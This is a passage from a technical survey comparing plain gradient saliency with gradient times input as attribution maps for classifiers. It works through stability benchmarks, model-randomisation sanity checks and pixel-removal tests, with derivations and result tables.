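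The paper tested the measures on three tabular datasets, with 100 test cases and 50 altered copies of each case. Its text describes SmoothGrad as the most stable method but gives no separate figures for plain gradient saliency and gradient times input.

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) published results for both maps on eight datasets. One is synthetic, and the others cover subjects such as credit, income, bail decisions and heart disease. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They scaled every input to the range 0 to 1 and kept the signs of the scores.

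Their formula compares the lengths of whole maps, so it doesn't divide by single scores that may be zero. For a map $f$ and the input $x$, it is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|\,/\,\|f(x)\|}{\|x-x'\|\,/\,\|x\|}.$$

The other two versions replace the input in the denominator with the first hidden layer or with the output probabilities. To make the altered copies $x'$, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to $x$. They kept 100 copies with an unchanged prediction for each of up to 1,000 test cases.

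The tables give the logarithm of the average score, apparently to base $e$. When the input changes by about 0.00001 of its length, a map of random numbers changes by roughly its own length. That ratio is around 100,000, and its natural logarithm, 11.5, is close to the score of about 12 that random maps received. A log score of 0 means the map changes by the same percentage as the input, and if the base is $e$, a difference of 0.7 between two log scores means a factor of two between the average scores.

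### Logistic regression

| Dataset | Gradient, against input | Product, against input | Gradient, against output | Product, against output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.49 | 2.50 | 0.85 | 2.82 |
| German Credit | −0.01 | 0.47 | −0.21 | 3.10 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Adult Income | 3.75 | 3.79 | 2.34 | 3.46 |
| COMPAS (bail) | 2.33 | 2.41 | 1.86 | 4.37 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 2.77 | 2.84 | 2.86 | 4.79 |
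| Framingham (heart disease) | 1.25 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 3.55 |

The two maps are almost equally stable when measured against the input. The largest gap is 0.48, a factor of 1.6, on German Credit. On Framingham the gap is 0.16, or 17%.

Relative to changes in the model's output, gradient times input is less stable than the plain gradient on every dataset. Their scores differ by 2.75 on Framingham, a factor of about 16. The gap is widest on the diabetes dataset, where the plain gradient scored −2.04 and gradient times input scored 2.75.

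The algebra of small changes explains both results. The logit of a logistic regression is linear, so its gradient would never change. The gradient's scores in the table are far too large for that, which implies that the maps explain the probability $p$. Its gradient is $g_i = p(1-p)\,w_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of input $i$. For a tiny step $d$, the two maps change by about

$$\Delta g_i \approx (1-2p)(w\cdot d)\,g_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(x_ig_i) \approx (1-2p)(w\cdot d)\,x_ig_i + d_ig_i.$$

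The probability changes by $p(1-p)(w\cdot d)$. The gradient's change is also proportional to $w \cdot d$, so the ratio of the two changes is the same for every direction of the step. The change in gradient times input has an extra term, $d_ig_i$, which remains even when $w \cdot d$ is zero.

If two inputs are both 0.5 and have equal weights, raising the first by 0.00001 and lowering the second by 0.00001 leaves the probability and the gradient unchanged, but one product rises by 0.002% and the other falls by 0.002%. Dividing this change by an output change of zero gives an infinite score. Random steps rarely cancel exactly, but the measure takes the worst of 100 steps, and some of those nearly cancel.

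The extra term has much less effect on the comparison with the input. By itself, it changes the map by roughly the same percentage as the input changes, which gives a log score of about 0. It therefore matters most where the gradient is very stable. In the table, German Credit has both the lowest gradient score against the input and the widest gap.

A high output-side score is questionable evidence against gradient times input. If an investor moves money between two funds with equal returns, the total stays the same, but each fund contributes a different share of it. A map of contributions should show that change. The change raises the score because the measure is based on the assumption that the explanation should stay the same when the output does, which suits a map of sensitivities better.

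### Small neural networks

For the ReLU networks, OpenXAI also compares each map's change with the change in the first hidden layer. Each cell gives the log score for the gradient, followed by the log score for gradient times input.

| Dataset | Against input | Against hidden layer | Against output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5.29 / 5.21 | 4.23 / 4.13 | 5.47 / 5.33 |
| German Credit | 3.18 / 3.19 | 3.06 / 3.06 | 3.24 / 3.96 |
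| HELOC | 3.53 / 3.69 | 3.00 / 3.18 | 4.49 / 5.32 |
| Adult Income | 5.73 / 5.79 | 3.98 / 4.02 | 3.58 / 4.20 |
| COMPAS | 4.68 / 4.99 | 3.96 / 4.30 | 4.30 / 5.46 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 4.44 / 4.59 | 3.78 / 3.96 | 4.22 / 5.57 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 4.37 / 4.59 | 4.54 / 4.77 | 8.42 / 8.72 |
| Framingham | 5.06 / 5.09 | 4.19 / 4.21 | 4.50 / 4.87 |

Measured relative to the input, gradient times input is slightly less stable than the plain gradient on seven of the eight datasets, but the largest gap is 0.31 and most of the gaps are smaller than their standard errors. Measured relative to the output, it is also less stable on seven datasets, by 0.30 to 1.35. None of these gaps reaches twice its standard error if the two maps' errors are treated as independent, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than the result on any single dataset.

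Averaged over the eight datasets, the output-side gap is 2.5 for logistic regression and 0.65 for the networks. The gap is probably smaller for the networks because a few of the steps switch a ReLU and make the gradient jump. Dividing a jump by a step of 0.00001 gives a very large number, so a few test cases can dominate the average for both maps, and multiplying by the input often changes a jump's relative size very little. The large standard errors for the networks are consistent with this explanation.

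Agarwal and colleagues average OpenXAI's results over all datasets and both types of model, and describe the two maps as being on roughly the same order of magnitude. Against the input, the average is 3.16 for the gradient and 3.37 for the product, so the description is fair. Against the output, the averages are 2.91 and 4.49, which differ by a factor of almost five because the scores are natural logarithms. Combining the models also hides how much of that difference comes from logistic regression.

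These results agree with the derivation, but they don't test gradients that jump mainly at dark pixels, where the product should be more stable. The largest of these datasets has 60 input columns, while a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and a low age or income isn't comparable to a black background.

### Few certified pixels on ImageNet

Anani and colleagues tested both maps on photographs in 2025, using certification, which gives a guarantee instead of searching for bad cases. Their method, randomised smoothing, marks the top-scoring pixels of a map, say the top 50%, as important and the rest as unimportant. It then adds random noise to the image 100 times and repeats the labelling for each noisy copy. The method certifies a label for a pixel if the copies show with high confidence that the pixel would get that label more than 75% of the time, and otherwise abstains.

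The noise had a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.15$. The theory of randomised smoothing then guarantees that the certified label stays the same for any image change of length up to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The guarantee covers the majority label over noisy copies. It doesn't cover the original map, which can still change abruptly.

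On ResNet-18, gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients all had almost no certified pixels when computed for the input image. LRP and RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records the effect, had many more. Gradient-based methods did about as badly on the transformer as on the convolutional networks.

Anani and colleagues attribute the failure to methods' reliance on the size of the input, and they name gradient times input and integrated gradients. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient also failed, and it isn't multiplied by the input. Unstable gradients are a more plausible common cause.

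The example maps do show a difference. In overlays of the certified top pixels at several cut-offs, some pixels remained for the plain gradient, but for gradient times input the certification method abstained on almost all of them at every radius. The product also changes directly with the pixel value, which could explain this. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of this size often moves a value of 0.2 to 0.05 or 0.35, which changes the product by 75% even if the gradient stays the same. But this comparison rests on a few pictures, so it is weak evidence that the plain gradient is more stable.

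Two features of the test limit what a low share of certified pixels shows. First, an abstention means only that the test found no guarantee, and the result depends on the number of noisy copies. When Anani and colleagues raised the threshold from 75% to 95%, the certified share fell to zero for every method, which they attributed to too few samples. Second, the added noise is much stronger than the changes the certificate covers. A change of length 0.10 spread evenly over 150,528 values is about 0.00026 per value, and the noise is nearly 600 times as large.

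A high certified share can be just as misleading. With a cut-off at the top 10%, even a map of random numbers leaves each pixel outside the top group in 90% of copies, so pixels are easily certified as unimportant. Pixels certified as important are more informative. When the maps were computed at the network's last spatial layer, the plain gradient had one of the highest certified shares on the convolutional networks, but only because it produced an almost constant grid pattern, and it located the right object about as well as chance.

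### Images with similar logits

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that stability tests often measure the model instead of the attribution method.

In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel produced images that the network misclassified about half the time. Raising the limit to 0.06 increased the share to 85%, though the images still looked similar. The researcher's choice of noise level therefore affects how often the network misclassifies images in the test.

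Their alternative compares images for which the model gives similar outputs. For each image, they train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. An added penalty keeps the predicted class the same and the logit within a chosen distance of the original image's logit. The stability score is the average distance between the original image's attribution map and the maps of the generated images.

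They applied this measure and several older ones to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one accurate model and one poor one, such as a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9% accuracy and another with 56.9%. One of the older measures ranked the methods differently depending on the quality of the model. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both.

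Kiourti and colleagues describe gradient times input and integrated gradients as having low robustness, but don't describe gradient saliency that way. This is the clearest judgment against gradient times input on images, though there are two reasons to discount it.

Their measure uses the raw distance between maps, without dividing by the size of the map. A method with large scores therefore tends to look unstable whichever model it explains, which could also produce the same ranking of methods for good and bad networks. As earlier examples showed, raw distances can make either map look more stable, depending on the pixel encoding.

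They also allowed the logit to differ by up to 5 in the examples they show. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient times input scores add up to the logit, a property called completeness, so if the logit changes by 5, the sum of the scores must also change by 5. Completeness would then require some of the change that counts against gradient times input. Plain gradient scores don't have to add up to the logit.

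### Top pixels that move slightly

Many studies instead count how many of the highest-scoring pixels stay in the top group after the image is altered. If the maps for the original and altered images share 400 of their top 1,000 pixels, the overlap is 40%. This measure doesn't depend on the maps' units, but it counts a pixel replaced by its immediate neighbour as a complete miss.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that counting only exact matches between top pixels makes maps look more fragile than they are. They count a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within a few rows and columns of it. For integrated gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, an attack designed to change the top pixels reduced the exact overlap to about 40%. Allowing a shift of one pixel raised one version of the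 score to over 90%.

They compared the plain gradient with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which are related to gradient times input, but they did not test gradient times input itself. The table shows average overlaps on ImageNet after a perturbation with random signs, for ResNet-50 networks. Adversarial training means training on images altered to cause as much error as possible.

| Training | Method | Same pixel | Within three pixels |
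|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient | 38% | 79% |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% |
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% |
| Adversarial | Gradient | 17% | 72% |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 56% | 97% |
| Adversarial | Integrated gradients | 19% | 73% |

The plain gradient kept more of its top pixels than either related method when the network was trained normally, but fewer than both when it was trained adversarially. This is only indirect evidence about gradient times input, but it suggests that which map is more stable can depend on how the network was trained.

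The figures with a three-pixel allowance are high partly because the allowance lets unrelated maps match by chance. It gives each top pixel a window of 7 by 7, or 49 pixels. If the map has 1,000 top pixels, the number used in another of the paper's ImageNet experiments, and they are scattered at random over an image of 224 by 224, the windows cover about 62% of it. Two random maps would therefore score about 62%, so 71% is a modest result. Without the allowance, two random maps would overlap by only about 2%, so 26%, though low, is well above chance.

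Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a perturbation. They report that 70% of the results agreed with their more tolerant measure, but they counted several answers as agreement, including that the two maps were different but both related to the image. The survey supports the view that small shifts often don't matter to viewers, though it can't show whether the shifted pixels affect the model's output.

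### Averaging and training compared with multiplying

OpenXAI lets us compare the effect of multiplying by the input with that of averaging gradients. Its version of integrated gradients averages the gradients along the path from the baseline, without multiplying by the input. For logistic regression, averaging improved the gradient's log score against the input by 0.77 to 1.50 on the seven datasets in the table, while multiplying worsened it by at most 0.48. In the networks, averaging also improved the score against the hidden layer on all eight datasets, by 0.84 to 2.61. Against the output, it improved the score on four datasets and worsened it on the other four.

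SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave the opposite result. In logistic regression, its stability relative to changes in the input scored 7 to 9 points worse than the plain gradient's, close to the scores of random maps. The likely cause is chance variation, because each map used 500 noise samples and two maps made from different samples never match exactly. A chance difference of 1%, divided by a relative input change of 0.00001, gives a ratio of 1,000 and a log score of 6.9. The poor scores probably reflect the size of the steps more than SmoothGrad's usefulness.

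The original paper on relative stability found that SmoothGrad was the most stable method, on average 12.7% more stable than the others by the measures based on hidden layers and outputs. All seven of its authors also worked on OpenXAI. If the choice of formula and settings can move a method from best to nearly worst, a small difference in stability between gradient saliency and gradient times input deserves little weight.

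Bhusal and colleagues tested changes to the model itself, using images. They trained three versions of a network on each dataset: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a Gaussian blur applied to the values in an early layer. They measured the output-side stability of the plain gradient and of integrated gradients, this time including the multiplication by the input. Lower scores are again better.

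| Dataset | Method | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

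Adversarial training made every output-side score worse, and the blur recovered part of the loss. Under random noise in the input, though, adversarial training made the maps more similar to the originals, and the blur increased the similarity further. Whether the training appears to help can therefore depend on which change the measure uses for comparison. Accuracy on ImageNette also fell, from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the blur.

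On all three datasets, switching from the plain gradient to integrated gradients changed the score more than adversarial training did. The switch improved the score on Fashion-MNIST but worsened it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Integrated gradients combines averaging with multiplication, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The score may have improved on Fashion-MNIST because its images show clothes on a black background, where multiplying by the input removes unstable gradients if black is encoded as 0. The photographs in the other two datasets lack a uniform background.

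## Why can the product's map look unchanged after the model is randomised?

Randomisation tests replace what the model has learned but keep the image fixed. A gradient-times-input map often looks much the same afterwards because it is the gradient multiplied by the image. Any feature of the map that survives randomisation can't be evidence of what the model learned. Stability measurements instead keep the model fixed and change the image slightly.

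### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output down to the input, and recomputed the map at each step. They randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 blocks, including the biases and batch-normalisation values. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

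Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the two rankings, giving 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. They calculated it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values.

The plain gradient map changed when the model was randomised, so it passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave practically the same map even when every weight was random.

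In the gradient times input map for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the model had random weights. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high for absolute values. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, the signed correlation curves for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients coincided.

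For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for over 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stay the same after the diagnoses are randomised, the explanations can't have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

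The plain gradient changed here too. The product's signs changed, but the digit stayed clearly visible, especially on MNIST, where the background pixels are zero. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

### What two unrelated maps share

A short calculation shows how the signed and absolute results can differ so much. Let $u$ be the gradient before randomisation and $v$ the gradient afterwards. Suppose that the two are independent of each other and of the image $x$, and that both have a mean of zero. The signed products are then uncorrelated:

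$$E[(xu)(xv)] = E[x^2]\,E[u]\,E[v] = 0.$$

The absolute products are $|x||u|$ and $|x||v|$, which share the factor $|x|$. A bright pixel tends to score high in both maps, and a pixel of value zero scores zero in both. If $u$ and $v$ have a variance of 1 and a mean absolute value of $m$, the correlation of the absolute products is

$$\frac{m^2\,\text{Var}(|x|)}{E[x^2] - m^2\,(E|x|)^2}.$$

Take an image like an MNIST digit, with 80% of its pixels at 0 and 20% at 1, and let $u$ and $v$ be Gaussian. Then $m^2 = 2/\pi \approx 0.637$. The means of $|x|$ and $x^2$ are both 0.2, so the variance of $|x|$ is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. This gives

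$$\frac{0.637 \times 0.16}{0.2 - 0.637 \times 0.04} = \frac{0.102}{0.175} \approx 0.58.$$

For plain gradients, $|u|$ and $|v|$ share nothing, so their correlation is 0.

The rank correlation is higher still because the black pixels are all tied. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the black pixels share the average rank of 0.4 in both maps, while the white pixels have ranks from 0.8 to 1, with an average of 0.9. The gap between the two groups accounts for 0.0400 of the total variance of 0.0407. This gap is the same in both maps, but the order of the white pixels in one map is unrelated to their order in the other, so the rank correlation is 0.0400/0.0407, or about 0.98.

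| Map of the same picture | Signed correlation | Correlation of absolute values | Rank correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, black = 0 and white = 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Product, black = −1 and white = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every pixel has an absolute value of 1, so the shared factor is constant and the correlation disappears. The same picture and model behaviour can therefore pass or fail the test, depending on the encoding. Photographs have more varied tones, and if their values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation of absolute values would be 0.30.

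In a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each image by two different random vectors and compared the products using all their measures. The image dominated the product even when the two vectors were very different. They concluded that methods that multiply the gradient by the input might "mostly return the input" when gradients are noisy, as they tend to be.

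The calculation also applies to stability. If a tiny change to an image scrambled the gradient completely, the plain gradient map would have a correlation of 0 with the old one, but for the digit-like image, the absolute product maps would still have a rank correlation of about 0.98. That part of the product's apparent stability comes from the image, so it is not evidence about the model.

In a real network, the gradient depends on the image. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds up the outputs. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine units around it are on. In a flat region, all nine receive the same input, so they are all on or all off, and neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs. Even a plain gradient map can therefore show edges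 when the weights are random.

### Is the map at fault, or the measure?

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, defended integrated gradients against an earlier version of these results. They attributed the high correlation to ignoring the signs and including pixels that must score zero whatever the network does. In their simulation, the rank correlation between two unrelated sets of positive scores exceeded 0.8 when half the pixels were zero in both. The calculation above gives 0.86 for that case. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black.

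They repeated the weight test on 50 MNIST images with a black baseline. With signs kept, the correlation between the maps from the trained and randomised networks fell to 0. With absolute values, counting only non-black pixels, it dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at around 0.4. To test whether the shared image alone explained this, they multiplied the digits by random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424. The trained and randomised networks' maps were therefore about as similar as you would expect if their gradients were unrelated.

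This suggests that a better benchmark for gradient times input is noise multiplied by the image, since a network with random weights produces that kind of product map. To check their measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared product maps with masks of pure noise and found rank correlations of about 0.001, which makes any large correlation look like a failure.

Sundararajan and Taly also point out that rescaling each map to the same range hides changes in its total. Integrated gradients are complete, so their total follows the logit, and it approached zero as the weights became random. The product's total also follows the logit in a network without biases.

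Another defence of the product is that it still gives each pixel's exact contribution relative to zero if the randomised model is linear. Black pixels contribute nothing to the model's output and the digit's pixels contribute everything, so a digit-shaped map is correct for the random model as well as the trained one.

This defence applies to the scores, but not to the way people usually read the map. If the trained and randomised models both give digit-shaped maps, the digit's shape isn't evidence that training taught the network to look at the digit. The evidence lies in the signs and relative sizes of the scores within the digit, which are hard to see in an absolute-value map. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, but agree that visualisation needs more work. They claim only that the experiment didn't show the methods to be untrustworthy.

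### Making the classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora tried to remove the shared image from the map itself. They noticed that when a network classified a handwritten 3, the product map for every class showed the 3, including the maps for "5" and "7". Something that appears in every class's map can't explain why the network preferred one class. Their method, Competitive Gradient times Input, has three steps:

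1. Compute the gradient of every class's logit and multiply each by the input, which gives one product map per class.
2. At each input value, compare the chosen class's score with the scores for all the other classes.
3. Keep a positive score only if no other class has a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. Set everything else to zero.

With three classes and "3" as the chosen class, four pixels might come out as follows.

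| Pixel | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "7" | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Pixel B supports "3", but it supports "5" even more, so it doesn't help to explain why the network chose "3".

Gupta and Arora tested the method on VGG-19 with a photograph of a bird. The ordinary product map still showed the bird whichever single layer they randomised, and also after they randomised several blocks from the top down. The competitive map went almost blank when they randomised only the final layer. They then trained an AlexNet on MNIST with shuffled labels to over 98% accuracy. The digit 3 was visible in the ordinary product map but not in the competitive one. On the trained VGG-19, they judged the competitive maps to be similar in quality to ordinary product maps.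 They made these comparisons using example pictures and gave no similarity scores.

They argue that the maps go blank because, with random gradients, each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so a pixel becomes zero with probability $1 - 1/k$. But their rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so the share of pixels it keeps is closer to $2/k$ if positive and negative scores are equally likely. That is 0.2% for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but 20% of the nonblack pixels for the ten MNIST digits.

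Gupta and Arora use approximate completeness to explain why competition doesn't also wipe out the map of a trained network. In an accurate network, the chosen logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so the chosen class has a larger total score to distribute and should win more pixels. They add that if each class concentrates its score on 20% of the pixels, two classes should compete on only about 4%. This second argument is weaker with 1,000 classes, because if each class's pixels were independent of the others', a pixel important to one class would also be important to about 200 others.

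Passing the test this way doesn't show that the surviving pixels are the right ones. A method could copy the photograph when the network gives its top class a probability above 0.5, and otherwise return a blank map. Random weights would usually make the network less confident and the map blank, so the method would pass, but its maps would contain no information about which pixels mattered. Competitive Gradient times Input does use pixel-level information, but the randomisation tests don't measure how good that information is. Like the plain product, it also gives a score of zero to any pixel with a value of zero, even if that pixel matters.

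### A test that rewards noise

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the weight test to rank methods. They started from the finding that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the test but beat the gradient and the product when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring parts of the image.

Their first explanation concerns the structural similarity index, another of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. For two matching patches $P$ and $Q$ from two maps, it multiplies a factor that compares their average scores by a factor that compares their patterns. The pattern factor is

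$$\frac{c + 2\,\text{Cov}(P, Q)}{c + \text{Var}(P) + \text{Var}(Q)},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The factor for the averages contains a similar constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the pattern factor is close to zero. Since low similarity counts as success, a map of random numbers does extremely well.

Binder and colleagues argue that this favours the plain gradient, because its values in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and that the product contains the same noise. In these tests, the gradient's noise therefore makes the product's maps look more sensitive to the model than they are, while multiplying by the same image makes them look less sensitive. The structural similarity index is also close to 1 when both patches are almost blank, because the constants in its formula then dominate. This may partly explain why Adebayo and colleagues found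 high structural similarity for the product even though they kept the signs for that measure.

The second explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, later layers can't either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so it was reasonable for the map to stay similar.

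Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a randomised unit receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By their theorem, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. They also prove that the product's scores at a single unit reflect such differences, as do those of several other methods. A map that keeps some of the bird may therefore be an accurate description of the randomised network.

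They conclude that the test should have only two results, pass or fail. It can show whether a map changes with the model at all, but a larger change doesn't mean the map is better. They suggest that randomising from the bottom up might avoid some of these problems, because it removes the strong early signals first.

### Pictures with more than one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can also decide the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to it. Similar maps therefore don't show that a method ignores the model.

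They designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. Both networks were 99% accurate. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the one from a particular group of five classes. This network was about 77% accurate.

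In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, while the maps for random networks looked clearly different. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but now did as well as the gradient. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

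They didn't test gradient times input, but it would probably also do better on these tasks. With random weights, its map should contain both objects, because both have nonzero pixels. With trained weights, the gradient on the irrelevant object should be small, and multiplying by the input would keep it small. The improvement would come from the gradient, though, and the multiplication would still add the outline of whatever the gradient highlights.

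### Revised tests since 2024

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) contains the most useful revision of the weight test for comparing the two maps. It proposes two new versions and applies them to ten attribution methods, including gradient saliency, the signed gradient and gradient times input. The experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and a small network, LeNet, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

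The first version randomises from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the original network with the randomised one. Averaging made the gradient-based maps look considerably more similar before and after randomisation, as expected if noise had been lowering their similarity, but it barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only part of the differences.

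The second version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the bins. The result is the relative increase in entropy after full randomisation:

$$\frac{\text{entropy after} - \text{entropy before}}{\text{entropy before}}.$$

A random network's map should be more disordered, so one test measures how much the disorder increases after randomisation. This keeps the signs of the scores and avoids giving a good result merely because the two maps are uncorrelated. But the product still includes the image. On an MNIST digit with black encoded as 0, about 80% of the product's scores stay in the histogram bin containing zero, whatever the weights.

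The methods' rankings changed a great deal between the original test and the entropy version, and no method was consistently best. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient-based methods. A purely random map usually ranked low under the entropy version, but not always last. Every method's map changed to some extent when the weights became random, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods, including gradient saliency and gradient times input, pass the test in its pass-or-fail form.

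The study also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give similar results after a minor disturbance to the images or the model and different results after a severe one. A perfect score is 1. One group of methods in the study contained gradient saliency, gradient times input and a version of LRP.

| Task | Original test | With averaging | With entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.653 | 0.610 | 0.717 |
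| MNIST, LeNet | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.740 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.691 | 0.658 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.651 |

For this group, the entropy test was clearly more reliable on the two small datasets, but the difference on ImageNet was small and within the reported variation. The averaging version scored slightly below the original on all four tasks. None of the tests is reliable enough to show whether gradient saliency or gradient times input depends more on the model.

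Researchers still use the weight test, but with less confidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and describes the result as a complementary diagnostic because of the criticisms by Binder and colleagues. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes randomisation checks alongside tests of localisation, stability and pixel removal. It evaluates the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but not gradient times input on its own. Sarpong and Commey call the two original tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

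## Which map better identifies the pixels the model relies on?

Which map does better depends on how the test alters the pixels. Tests that set pixels to zero favour gradient times input, and tests that add equally strong noise to every input favour the plain gradient. The most detailed numbers for both maps come from a benchmark that adds noise to customer and patient records, where the plain gradient usually does better. On photographs, both maps scored well below several other methods in a test with blurred patches.

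### How a removal test works

A removal test checks a map's ranking by tampering with the image. The usual version, called deletion, has four steps:

1. Compute the map and rank the pixels, or small patches of them, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked few with something else, such as black, grey or a blurred copy.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the logit or probability of the original class.
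4. Replace the next few and repeat until nothing is left of the picture.

The result is a curve of the output against the share of the image replaced. If the map ranked the pixels well, the output falls early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. In both tests, a map should score better than a random ordering of the pixels.

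These tests are appealing because they don't require knowing the right map in advance. But the replacement chosen in step 2 can determine which map scores better.

### The replacement decides the ranking

If a test changes pixel $i$ from $x_i$ to $r_i$, the first-order estimate of the fall in the output is

$$(x_i - r_i)\,g_i.$$

When the replacement is zero, this is $x_i g_i$, the score from gradient times input. If the test instead adds a small amount $e$ to the pixel, the output changes by about $e\,g_i$. If $e$ is the same for every pixel, ranking the pixels by this change gives the same order as ranking them by gradient.

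For the linear model $S = x_1 + 4x_2$ and an image with one bright pixel and one dark pixel, (0.9, 0.1), the gradient is (1, 4) and gradient times input is (0.9, 0.4). The two maps therefore rank the pixels in opposite orders.

| Alteration of one pixel | Change in logit, bright pixel | Change in logit, dark pixel | Map that ranks the changes correctly by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Product |
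| Add 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 | Gradient |
| Set to 1 | +0.1 | +3.6 | Gradient |
| Set to 0.5 | −0.4 | +1.6 | Gradient |

The model and the image are the same in every row. Gradient times input wins only when the replacement matches its own baseline.

Replacing pixels with blurred values matches neither map. In a flat patch of bright sky, the blurred values are almost the same as the originals, so $x_i - r_i$ is close to zero, but gradient times input multiplies the gradient there by nearly 1. A pixel in a dark bird against that sky might change from 0.1 to 0.7 when blurred, yet gradient times input multiplies its gradient by only 0.1.

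### The same bias in the infidelity score

Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed, checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Let $I$ be the list of amounts that an alteration subtracts from the input values, and $\Phi$ the map under test. The formula is

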